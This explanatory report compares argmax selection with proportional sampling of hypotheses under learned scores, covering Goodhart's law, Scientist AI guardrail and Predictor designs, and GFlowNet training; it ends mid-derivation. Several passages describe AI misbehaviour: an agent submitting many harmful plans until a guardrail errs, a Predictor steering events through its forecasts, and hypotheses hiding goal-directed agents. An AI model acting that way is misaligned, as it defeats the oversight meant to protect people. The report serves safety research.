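# Sampling hypotheses in proportion to a learned score instead of picking the highest-scoring one

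## Hypotheses, learned scores and ways of choosing

Automated hypothesis search uses computer programs to find explanations for data. Such a program proposes many candidate explanations (hypotheses), scores each one by how good it is, and picks one or several. A hypothesis can be a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects), a short program that reproduces how a game behaves, or a set of statements about the world. In recent systems, a trained neural network often supplies part or all of the score, so the score can be wrong.

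A program that always picks the highest-scoring hypothesis may get a good one or one that the network has overrated. Each extra hypothesis it tries adds another chance of picking an overrated one. It can instead draw hypotheses at random, so that better-scoring ones come up more often but the rest still come up sometimes. Designs for a "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, rely on this kind of sampling. They often use generative flow networks, which are neural networks that learn to produce objects in proportion to a score.

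### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics has a standard way of grading a hypothesis h against data D. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability that the data would turn out as they did if the hypothesis were true. Multiply the two, divide by a sum that makes all the results add up to 1, and the answer is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data:

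P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here P(D) is the total of P(D | h) × P(h) over every hypothesis there is.

Suppose someone finds the lawn wet one morning, and suppose (unrealistically) that only three explanations are possible.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a wet lawn | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dew | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 54% |
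| Sprinkler | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 16% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.50 | 100% |

Dew is the most probable explanation at first because dew is common. But it seldom soaks a lawn, so rain becomes more probable, at 54%. The same person then finds that the road is dry. If a dry road has a probability of 0.05 after rain and 0.90 under each of the other two explanations, multiplying again gives a posterior of 61% for dew, 33% for the sprinkler and 6% for rain. Anyone who had kept only rain would have discarded the two explanations that now hold 94% of the probability.

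The priors above are made up, but there is a principled way to set them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the Scientist AI plan, halves a theory's prior for each extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore has a prior 1,024 times smaller, and must make the data 1,024 times more probable to reach the same posterior probability. The priors depend on the language used to write the theories, and the paper leaves that choice open.

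Products of many small probabilities are hard to work with, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of rain's 0.27 is about −1.31, measured in nats. If two hypotheses differ by 1 nat, their scores differ by a factor of about 2.72. The ten extra bits above equal about 6.9 nats.

### A sum with too many terms

The sum in the lawn example is easy to compute because it has only three terms. Deleu (2025), in *Generative Flow Networks*, counts about 10^18 causal graphs on ten variables and about 10^72 on twenty, including only graphs whose arrows never form a loop. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would need some 32 years for ten variables and about 3 × 10^55 years for twenty. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) gives the same reason for approximating the posterior over graphs, which nobody can compute exactly outside a few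 limited settings. The full sum for a real wet lawn is also hard to compute, since it runs over snow, sleet, burst pipes, causes that nobody thought to write down, and every combination of these.

A program can, at least in principle, compute the product of prior and likelihood for any one hypothesis. This product is the unnormalized score. Two such scores are enough to compare hypotheses, because P(D) cancels out of their ratio. Rain scores 0.27 and the sprinkler 0.08, so rain is 3.4 times as probable. Calculating a hypothesis's probability also requires the sum of its rivals' scores. A score of 0.27 means 54% if the rivals add up to 0.23, and 90% if they add up to 0.03, and a program that has only looked at some of the rivals can't determine that sum.

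Finding the highest-scoring hypothesis is also hard. Deleu notes that finding the best graph is NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly), even when no variable may have more than two direct causes. In practice, "the best hypothesis" means the best one that a heuristic search found.

### Where the score comes from, and where it goes wrong

The product has an exact formula for a few families of causal graphs. For other graphs, the likelihood contains an intractable sum of its own, because a graph doesn't assign probabilities to data until the strength of each arrow is fixed, and the likelihood has to average over all possible strengths. For hypotheses in ordinary language, there may be no formula at all. So people estimate the score, increasingly with a language model.

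In *Language and Experience* (2025), for example, a program learns to play simple video games, partly from its own play and partly from advice in words. Its hypotheses are small programs that describe the game's rules. Each hypothesis's score has three factors: the prior, the probability of the observed play under those rules, and the probability that a person who believed those rules would have given that advice. The language model LLaMA-3.1-70B supplies the last factor. The researchers concede that it is not an accurate model of human speakers, but argue that only the relative likelihoods of different hypotheses matter.

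That answer is right about errors that are the same under every theory. If the language model overrates the advice by a factor of five under all of them, the factor cancels. But if it overrates the advice by a factor of five under one theory and rates it correctly under a rival, the ratio between the two is off by a factor of five.

Other systems have different weaknesses. In *WorldLLM* (2025), one language model writes hypotheses about an environment, and another reads them and predicts what happens next. The likelihood is the probability that the second model gives to the true next state. This measures how well a language model predicts after reading a hypothesis, which is close to how good the hypothesis is but not the same, since its wording could happen to help the second model predict. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model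 proposes models of environments whose full state the agent cannot see, and a simulation estimates how well each one fits recorded behaviour. The score covers observations and actions, so mistakes about rewards, or about when an episode ends, affect the selection only indirectly, except in MineSweeper, where the researchers added a term for rewards. They also cut off each recorded run's score at −100 to stop failures of the simulation from dominating the result. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that two models that should score −150 and −400 on a run both get −100.

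The scoring error of a hypothesis is the log of its learned score minus the log of the score it should have had. An error of +2 nats multiplies the score by about 7.4. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the same idea with the sign reversed (true value minus learned value) for the networks that grade chatbot answers. They place the worst errors where the grader had few training examples. The same mechanism should affect hypothesis scores, which is a problem when searching for new explanations, because these tend to be unlike the training examples.

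### Argmax, proportional sampling and the exponent

R(h) is the learned score of hypothesis h, a positive number that should equal prior times likelihood. Argmax selection takes the hypothesis with the highest R(h). Proportional sampling draws each hypothesis with probability R(h) divided by the sum of all the scores. If the scores are correct, proportional sampling draws from the posterior.

A single dial connects the two rules. Raise every score to a power, the exponent beta, before sampling:

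probability of drawing h = R(h)^beta / (sum of R(h′)^beta over all hypotheses h′)

Take four hypotheses with scores 1, 3, 4 and 8.

| Score | Beta = 1 | Beta = 2 | Beta = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 1.1% | about 0.0000001% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 10.0% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 17.8% | 0.098% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 71.1% | 99.90% |

If hypotheses are sampled in proportion to their scores raised to the power beta, then beta = 1 gives proportional sampling, and a hypothesis with score 8 comes up twice as often as one with score 4. It comes up four times as often at beta = 2 and 1,024 times as often at beta = 10. Argmax is the limit as beta grows. At beta = 0 the scores have no effect, and each of the four hypotheses comes up a quarter of the time.

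Beta = 1 is the only setting at which correct scores give correct probabilities. Setting beta to 2 squares both the prior and the likelihood, which amounts to counting all the evidence twice. The sampler then favors high-scoring hypotheses more strongly than the evidence justifies.

Proportional sampling is less accurate than argmax for a single guess at the true hypothesis, even when the scores are perfect. If the four scores above are exactly right, picking the hypothesis with a score of 8 is right 50% of the time, while a proportional draw is right only 35% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities, 90/256). The reason to sample must therefore be either wanting to see the whole range of plausible explanations or not trusting the score.

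### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now refers more broadly to a number that tracks what people want but stops doing so once they start choosing things by it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

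- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses for the noise in the measure. Among a thousand causal graphs that explain the data equally well, the top scorer is the one that the network's noise pushed up the most.
- Extremal: strong selection ends up in a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A network that learned to score graphs with five to ten arrows gives its top mark to a graph with forty, a kind it has never seen.
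- Causal: somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. Sound explanations tend to be long, so the network learns to like length, and a program that pads its hypotheses gains score without getting any closer to the truth.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the measure. A manufacturer that wants its product cleared of blame studies the scorer and submits an explanation written to please it.

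The padding example is adapted from one about the length of chatbot answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, criticizes the four-way split, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that Goodhart doesn't seem to have been talking about the regressional effect at all. The post may be right about the history, but this matters little for hypothesis search, because a graph that scores highest because of noise is a bad pick whatever the effect is called.

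According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law can arise from selection alone, without an intervention or an opponent. Changing the selection rule therefore affects both directly, though it does not help with both equally.

Sampling is mostly the wrong remedy for purely regressional error. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every hypothesis, the highest-scoring hypothesis is still the best bet, though it is not as good as its score suggests. Sampling would reduce the gap between score and true value but give worse picks. Correcting the score helps more. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a quantity that is normally distributed around 0 with variance 1, and a measurement of it that is always off by exactly 10, up or down with even odds. An option that measures 10.5 almost certainly has a true value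 of 0.5, and an option that measures −7.5 almost certainly has a true value of 2.5, so picking the highest measurement gets the worse option. A Bayesian estimate, which takes into account which true values are plausible, corrects for the noise and picks the better one. Demski and Garrabrant add that such estimates are often intractable, and that they can be trusted only if the prior reflects the real world well enough.

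The selection rule can help most with extremal error, because the damage comes from pushing the score too far. Quantilizers, one family of proposals, limit this by drawing at random from the best-scoring slice of a trusted distribution. Without such a limit, the damage depends on the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to hold, either in a weak form, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, or in a strong form, where it does harm.

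Sampling hypotheses in proportion to a learned score, rather than picking the highest-scoring one, reduces the effect of a causal error in the score but doesn't correct it. If the score wrongly rewards padding, a program that samples will pick padded hypotheses often instead of always, and those hypotheses will still score higher than they should.

When an adversary can add hypotheses, proportional sampling can do better or worse than argmax. Suppose an adversary adds a hypothesis with a score of 9 to the four above. Argmax now picks it every time, although its score is only slightly higher than that of the best honest hypothesis, while proportional sampling picks it 36% of the time (9 out of 25). But if the adversary adds ten copies, each worded a little differently, proportional sampling picks one of them 85% of the time, while argmax still picks one every time. Demski and Garrabrant argue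 that a large enough search space is bound to contain some elements that behave adversarially, even without an outside adversary.

### A rare output with the highest score

Appendix B.5 of *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a numerical example of a score that looks reliable but fails when optimized. The example is about training language models, so its outputs correspond to hypotheses in this report. A model can produce three outputs, here labelled A, B and C. Each has a true quality between 0 and 1 and some amount of a spurious feature, which human raters happened to reward but which is unrelated to quality. The learned reward is 60% quality and 40% spurious feature.

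| Output | How often the untuned model produces it | True quality | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Without selection, the model's outputs have an average quality of 0.743. The reward would look good to an engineer who checked it against quality on ordinary outputs, because A beats B on both, the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, and C appears only about once in a batch of fifty. But argmax on the reward picks C every time, which gives a quality of 0.4, worse than no selection.

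Gans gets there gradually, using what statisticians call an exponential tilt. It multiplies the frequency of each output by the exponential of beta times its reward and rescales the results to add up to 1. (He writes 1/λ where this text has beta, and a smaller λ means harder selection.) The reward here plays the part of a log-score, so beta is the same dial as before, except that the untuned model's frequencies stay in the formula as a starting point. He gives the two ends of the scale, and his formula fills in the middle:

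| Beta | Share of output C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.555 |
| No limit (argmax) | 100% | 0.400 |

Average quality rises and then falls as beta increases. A's reward beats B's by 0.14 and C's beats A's by only 0.02, so moderate pressure mostly moves probability from B to A, which improves quality. C's small advantage over A matters only under strong pressure. Raising beta in steps from 0 to 30 would therefore show an improvement at every step. At a beta of about 121, average quality is back where it started, and beyond that selection does net harm.

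With the same numbers, the result depends heavily on whether the score includes C's rarity. If it did, as a low prior would, C would score 0.02 times the exponential of 0.64, or about 0.04, against 0.91 for A, and even argmax would choose correctly. If the score ignores rarity and the program samples in proportion to the exponential of the reward alone, the three outputs come up 35%, 30% and 35% of the time, for an average quality of 0.633. This is far better than the 0.4 that argmax gets from the same reward, but worse than the untuned model. It is also no better than picking one of the three at random, because at beta = 1 the rewards are too close together for sampling to favor any output much.

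So if the score is wrong, what does drawing from it change?

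## What Scientist AI designs expect from sampling

The Scientist AI designs draw hypotheses mainly to average over them. The system's answer is the average of many hypotheses' predictions, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. The case for averaging doesn't apply to drawing one hypothesis and trusting it.

### The argument for keeping every theory

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* starts from the fact that several theories usually fit the same data. Suppose a survey finds that people who sleep badly also tend to be anxious. Bad sleep may cause anxiety, anxiety may cause bad sleep, or chronic pain may cause both, and the survey alone isn't enough to determine which is true.

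Ordinary training gives a model no reason to keep all three theories. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, adjusts a model to make the observed data as probable as possible. If three theories fit the data equally well, a model that puts all its probability on one scores the same as a model that spreads it across them. Training that maximizes a reward has the same problem, because any behavior that earns the top reward is equally good. The model may therefore settle on one theory arbitrarily and answer questions as if the other two didn't exist. This won't always happen, since maximum likelihood doesn't prevent a model from spreading its probability, and some variants add a bonus for doing so.

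The 2025 design trains toward the posterior instead. The posterior gives every plausible theory some probability, so a network that matches it includes them all. A generative flow network can learn to sample each theory roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, though a trained one may still miss some. As of early 2025, researchers had tried this only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. The paper acknowledges that nobody had yet shown how to scale it up.

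The last step is to average the explanations' predictions. If two explanations are equally good and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the system should report a sizeable chance of harm. Picking either explanation would give a confident answer that the evidence doesn't support. Statisticians call the averaged answer the posterior predictive. Nobody can list every theory, so a second network, the inference machine, learns to produce the averaged answer directly.

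Averaging should also help when a planner searches a simulated world for the best plan. A model that commits to one theory has rare errors, and a planner that searches hard enough will find them. The 2025 paper calls the resulting rewards, which exist only in the model, "false treasures". Suppose theories with 2% of the probability wrongly predict that a plan earns 100, and all the others correctly predict 0. The average is 2, so the planner has little reason to choose that plan. This works only when few theories share the error. If a mistake in the data leads every theory to predict 100, the average is also 100.

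### One draw or an average

Suppose a factory pump has shut down after a strange pressure reading, and someone asks whether restarting it would cause harm. Three theories could explain the reading. The gauge may be faulty (probability 0.5), in which case a restart is harmless. A seal may be worn (0.3), in which case a restart causes harm with probability 0.1. The pipe may be cracked (0.2), in which case a restart causes harm with probability 0.9.

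Argmax selection picks the faulty-gauge theory, which gives a harm probability of 0. The weighted average over the three theories is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.21. A single proportional draw gives 0, 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which theory is drawn.

To compare the three, suppose harm counts as a loss of 100, leaving the pump off counts as a loss of 15, and the posterior is correct. The table also gives the expected squared error (lower is better), where the error is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm.

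| Rule | Reported harm | Expected squared error | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0 | 0.210 | Restart | 21 |
| One proportional draw | 0, 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.287 | Restart 80% of the time | 19.8 |
| Average over all three | 0.21 | 0.166 | Leave off | 15 |

A single draw takes only slightly less computation than argmax, and its forecasts are worse. Averaging several draws fixes the forecasts, since the extra error is inversely proportional to the number of draws. The squared error is still higher than argmax's with two draws but lower with three, and the average of a hundred draws is typically within about 0.035 of the right answer. Rare theories require more draws. A theory with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred draws, which matters if it is the only one that predicts a disaster.

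An average can also hide disagreement between theories. It would still be 0.21 if all three theories predicted 0.21, instead of one predicting near-certain harm. The 2025 design partly addresses this with a guardrail, a check that can block another AI's actions. The guardrail considers many interpretations of a safety rule and can raise a warning if an action looks harmful under any reasonable one. A similar rule would stop the pump's restart because of the crack theory alone, even if the threshold for average harm were 0.25. This rule is more cautious than averaging, but it depends even more on finding every plausible theory.

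### The objection to randomizing

Decision theory offers a standard objection to choosing at random. Someone who has the right posterior and knows the loss from each mistake can calculate the expected loss of every option. The expected loss of a random choice is a weighted average of these, so some fixed choice is always at least as good. For example, leaving the pump off has an expected loss of 15 and restarting it has an expected loss of 21, so any random mixture of the two has an expected loss between 15 and 21.

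The objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to averaging. A system that averages over theories and then takes the option with the lowest expected loss is making the best fixed choice. It uses random draws only to estimate a sum that is too long to compute. If anything, the objection is a reason to average rather than act on a single draw.

It also assumes a correct posterior. When the learned score is wrong, some fixed choice still does at least as well as any random rule, but argmax on the wrong score may not select it. In Gans's example, argmax did worse than sampling from the same faulty reward, and always choosing output A would have beaten both. Randomizing limits the loss when nobody knows which option the error favors, but someone who knew could correct the score instead.

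A third reply applies to choices made in batches. The ten highest-scoring experiments may be ten versions of the same one, while ten sampled experiments are more likely to differ. The theorem still holds, since the best fixed batch is at least as good as a random one. But finding that batch requires scoring whole batches, and there are vastly more of those than single experiments.

### Drawing experiments and drawing plans

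The 2025 design does use individual draws to choose experiments. A generative flow network would sample experiments with a probability that increases with their information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. The guardrail would screen out dangerous experiments, and people would carry out or simulate the rest.

Computing the information gain exactly would require considering too many combinations of theories and outcomes, so a separate network learns to estimate it from synthetic examples. To make each example, the system draws a candidate experiment, a relevant theory from the posterior, and an outcome that the theory predicts. The training target is the log of the ratio between the outcome's probability under that theory and its probability averaged over all theories. The score for experiments is therefore also learned and has its own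 errors.

Even when information gain is computed exactly, the test with the highest gain may not be the one people want. In the pump example, a test that settles whether the gauge is faulty has an information gain of 0.69 nats, against 0.50 for a test that settles whether the pipe has a crack. But the crack test is worth more, because it lowers the expected cost from 15 to 6, while the gauge test lowers it only to 7.5. Picking the test with the highest information gain would always choose the gauge test, while sampling in proportion to information gain would choose the crack test 42% of the time.

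Plans are a harder case. The 2025 paper concedes that if someone asks the system for a plan, sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization, with similar risks. It also warns that a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules may lead to loopholes. Suppose, in an invented example, that 999 plans in 1,000 are ordinary and reach a very difficult goal one time in a million, while the remaining plan exploits a loophole and always reaches it. Asked for a plan given that the goal was met, a perfect proportional sampler picks the loophole 99.9% of the time. This happens even with an exponent of 1 and an error-free score, because conditioning on success favors plans that reliably succeed.

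One proposed countermeasure is for the guardrail to refuse any question whose premise is too improbable. It applies directly here, because the premise (that the goal was met) has a probability of only about 0.1%. The other is to ask for predictions about a world in which the system's answer has no effect. This removes the system's influence on its own forecasts but doesn't make the loophole plan any less likely to come up.

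The same paper mentions changing the sampler's temperature, which serves the same purpose as the exponent beta, to turn a generative flow network into an approximate optimizer. This would help the network find good short explanations at run time, but it would also move the sampler back toward argmax.

### What changed in 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design built around the Predictor, a single network that takes a question and returns a probability. Its training data separate observed facts from communication acts, which are records that somebody claimed something. If a newspaper reports that a bridge is unsafe, the dataset records only that the newspaper reported it. The claim that the bridge is unsafe is a latent statement, whose truth the system has to infer.

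The training objective must reach zero only when the Predictor's answers match the posterior. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements relevant to a question, and the Predictor estimates the probability that each is true. The system can then draw truth values for the statements from these probabilities, get the Predictor's answer given those values, and average the answers over many draws.

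In the pump example, the Explainer might propose "the pipe has a crack". The Predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.2, and assigns harm a probability of 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.0375 if it is false. The average probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.0375 = 0.21. If the Explainer instead proposes "the gauge is faulty", the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21. As long as the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, the choice of statement does not change the average.

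Little of this needs a sampler that produces whole theories in proportion to a score. The Predictor outputs a number. The Explainer proposes statements, but its definition doesn't specify how often it should propose each one. Proportional sampling is still needed for the truth values. The system has to draw "the pipe has a crack" as true 20% of the time, or the average will be wrong. The learned score here is the Predictor's own probability.

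*The Scientist AI* is an overview from LawZero, the organization building the system. In it, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the two parts the generator and the estimator, and they hold only the estimator to the highest standard of neutrality. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator judges them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier can use a powerful but untrusted prover.

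The comparison holds only to the extent that the estimator is consistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice the Predictor will never represent a perfectly consistent distribution. Suppose it wrongly gives harm a probability of 0.5 when the pipe has a crack, but gets everything else right. Going through the crack statement now gives 0.13, while the gauge statement still gives 0.21. With the costs above, 0.13 is low enough to restart the pump. A generator that favors certain statements could therefore change the decision without stating anything false. The training objective penalizes such inconsistencies, and for any recorded claim the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. Both measures reduce the problem, but the choice of statements may still matter.

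### Training that ignores consequences

The 2026 design also uses consequence-invariant training, in which the objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on what happens in the world after someone uses a prediction. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, and training may penalize it for forecasting them badly, but not for bringing about an outcome that somebody dislikes.

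A forecast can be accurate and still steer events. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of an upward step equals whatever the Predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could make the number drift to 10 and stay near it by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

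The formal definition rules this out with a symmetry. If a relabeling of future events leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, a consequence-invariant Predictor must give the relabeled question the same answer as the original. In the example, swapping up and down is such a relabeling, so an upward pull at −5 requires an equal downward pull at +5. Steering toward 10 would need an upward pull at both. The posterior has this symmetry, and the design calls for the training process to respect it too. The paper notes that the rule still allows steering toward 0, because that is symmetric.

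The authors argue from this that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Their theorem bounds the probability by the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise that share. To suggest how small the share might be, they imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 wrongly approved messages each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

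The paper presents the figure as an illustration and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the calculation behind the figure does, and that assumption is weak when the errors come from theories. If the network underrates the theory that flattery harms vulnerable people, it underrates the harm of many messages at once, so one scoring error can produce the coordinated pattern that the calculation treats as nearly impossible. The paper also says that neither quantity in the bound can be computed directly in practice, so its case that they are small rests on informal argument.

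### Where the scoring errors come from

The prior depends on the language chosen for writing theories. The 2026 paper calls for a broad and neutral prior, and its safety proof holds only relative to the posterior given by that prior and the data. If that posterior gives a hazard too low a probability, even a perfect Predictor will do the same.

The set of available theories also matters. Bengio and colleagues require it to contain at least one correct causal model, and they make this likely by allowing models to be programs of any length. However, a correct theory that needs a long program starts with a tiny prior. They accept that the posterior can be mistaken if the set is wrong or there is too little data.

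More data won't necessarily help if every available hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the better of two wrong hypotheses gives each observation a log-likelihood 0.01 nats higher on average. After 1,000 observations it leads by about 10 nats, which makes its likelihood about 22,000 times higher. Proportional sampling then picks it almost every time, as argmax would, and so gives a confident wrong answer.

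The 2025 design adds an error by estimating likelihoods with the inference machine. To score a theory, the network has to calculate how probable the theory makes the data, which often means summing over many unobserved details. A detailed theory tends to put most of its probability on a few configurations of those details. A network with limited computing power may miss them and underestimate the likelihood. If it finds only a thousandth of the total probability, the scoring error is −6.9 nats, as large as the penalty for making the theory ten bits longer.

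The paper presents this partly as a benefit. The equations of quantum physics are accurate but take too much computation to apply to large molecules, so a system with limited computing power would learn to prefer the approximations of chemistry, and for still larger systems the concepts of biology. That is reasonable for everyday prediction. But the learned score then measures whether a hypothesis is both true and easy to compute with, not only whether it is true, and the two differ when a hazard is hard to simulate.

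Suppose the crack theory needs an expensive simulation, and the network estimates its likelihood at only a tenth of the true value. The theory's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the averaged harm falls from 0.21 to 0.059, so the system now restarts the pump. The averaging over theories is done correctly, but the network's error carries through to the result. There may also be a feedback loop, since the theories generate synthetic data for training the inference machine. An underrated theory would supply fewer examples, so the network would train less on the theory it already handles badly.

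Labeling mistakes are another source of error in the 2026 design. If the software that prepares the data records a false claim as an observed fact, any theory that rules out the claim gets a likelihood of zero, however good it is otherwise. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare, and recommend checking data quality and abstaining more often in high-stakes uses.

### Objections to relying on the posterior

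The most direct objection is that nobody can compute the posterior, so a guarantee about it gives little assurance about a real system. Bengio and colleagues answer that their accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computing power, and that before then the system should keep a safety margin proportional to its approximation error and refuse to answer when unsure. This is sensible, but setting the margin requires estimating that error, which they leave to future work.

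Another objection, which the 2025 paper traces to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that the posterior may include hypotheses that explain the data well but contain hidden agents with goals of their own. A sampler that draws single hypotheses would sooner or later draw one. The paper replies that the extra bits needed to describe an agent lower a theory's prior, and that the agent's planning uses computing power the theory needs for accurate predictions. The first reply assumes that the agent is added to an otherwise good theory, so it has less force against a short theory that relies on an agent to explain the data. The 2026 paper adds that a posterior that gives such an agent substantial probability would also predict the harm it does, which would make the guardrail more cautious. That check works when predictions are averaged over theories, but not when a single hypothesis is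 drawn. The 2025 paper says that this threat needs more research.

A system that only observes also has trouble learning what causes what. The three theories about sleep and anxiety may fit the survey data equally well no matter how many people answer. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues' system averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right. Averaging represents the uncertainty honestly, but it may not help someone who wants to know whether treating the anxiety would improve the sleep. Answering that question takes an experiment, which people carry out in the 2025 design.

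Averaging over hypotheses also doesn't stop an AI agent from searching for actions whose harm the system underrates. This matters because the designers want to use the system as a guardrail for agents they don't trust. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, independently of one another. An agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans gets at least one through with a probability of 99.996%. The agent is doing argmax selection over actions instead of hypotheses, so it can exploit even random errors systematically. The 2025 proposal calls for a guardrail that is at least as capable as the agent it checks and spends extra computation on suspicious cases. The 2026 safety argument does not cover adversarial questions. Limiting the number of attempts would also help. With 20 plans instead of 1,000, the probability falls to 18%.

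## How a generative flow network learns to sample in proportion to a score

One way to sample hypotheses in proportion to their scores is to divide each score by the total and draw from the resulting probabilities. This works for four hypotheses but not for the 10^72 causal graphs on twenty variables, because there are too many scores to add up. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) avoids the sum by building each hypothesis in small steps and learning how probable each step should be.

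The method comes from drug design. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) wanted a program that proposes molecules for laboratory tests, guided by a quick-to-compute score that only roughly predicts the test results. (The first author is Emmanuel Bengio; Yoshua Bengio of the Scientist AI papers is also an author.) They sampled molecules in proportion to the score so that one overrated molecule and its near-copies wouldn't fill a batch.

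### Building a hypothesis in steps

A GFlowNet starts with an empty object, such as a causal graph with no arrows. At each step it either enlarges the object, for example by adding one arrow, or stops. Each partly built object is a state, and the sequence of states from the empty object to a finished hypothesis is a trajectory. The forward policy is the part of the network that gives the probability of each possible next step.

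Suppose a fridge is warm, and a program explains why in two steps. It first decides whether the fault lies in the power supply or in the fridge, then picks a specific cause. The four explanations again have scores of 1, 3, 4 and 8.

| Explanation | Score | Probability of first step | Probability of second step | Chance of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: blown fuse | 1 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 6.25% |
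| Power: loose plug | 3 | 0.25 | 3/4 | 18.75% |
| Fridge: broken thermostat | 4 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 25% |
| Fridge: door left open | 8 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 50% |

The scores add up to a total, Z, of 16. The two power explanations account for 4 of this, so the first step should choose the power supply with probability 0.25 and the fridge with probability 0.75. The open door accounts for 8 of the fridge's 12, so the second step should choose it with probability 2/3. The open door is then sampled with probability 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, which equals its share of the total score, 8/16.

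The word "flow" comes from picturing the steps as water pipes. Sixteen litres enter at the top, 4 run down the power pipe and 12 down the fridge pipe, and each explanation's outlet releases as many litres as its score. Flow conservation means that the amount of water entering a junction equals the amount leaving it. If this holds at every junction and every outlet releases an amount equal to its score, then a drop that takes each outgoing pipe with probability proportional to that pipe's flow will reach each outlet with probability proportional to the outlet's score.

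In the fridge example, you can compute the flows by adding up from the bottom. In a large problem, the network has to estimate them, so training needs a way to check the estimates without computing the full sum.

### Trajectory balance

The 2021 method trains the network to make the flow into each state match the flow out of it. But a correction near the end of a long trajectory may take many updates to reach the early steps. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, check a whole trajectory at once instead:

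Z × (forward probabilities multiplied together) = R(h) × (backward probabilities multiplied together)

The backward probabilities come from a backward policy, which gives a probability to each state that could have come just before the current one. In the fridge example, every state has one possible previous state, so these probabilities are all 1. For the open door, the left side is 16 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 8, which equals the score.

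An untrained network breaks this condition, and the loss measures by how much:

loss = [log(Z × forward product / (R(h) × backward product))]²

Z is a single number that the network learns along with its policies. Suppose Z starts at 10 and the network splits every choice evenly, so each explanation has a probability of 0.25. The left side is then 2.5 for every explanation. It should be 8 for the open door, which gives a loss of about 1.35, and 1 for the blown fuse, which gives a loss of about 0.84. Training makes the steps toward the door more probable and the steps toward the fuse less probable. It also raises Z, because the left side is too small for three of the four explanations.

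The logarithm makes the loss depend on ratios, so an error of a factor of two adds about 0.48 to the loss whether the score is 8 or 8 million. This helps because early states carry far more flow than late ones, and a loss based on plain differences would mostly reflect errors in the early states.

Whitammer and colleagues compared the training methods on two grids, each with 4,096 possible end points. All of them reached the same final error, but trajectory balance and detailed balance generally got there faster than flow matching, the 2021 method. Detailed balance checks one step at a time, while trajectory balance checks whole trajectories, which can make its updates noisier.

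### Why zero loss gives proportional sampling

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the balance condition holds exactly, and we can add it up over all the trajectories that end at a given hypothesis h.

- The left side adds up to Z times the total probability of reaching h by any route, which is Z × P(h).
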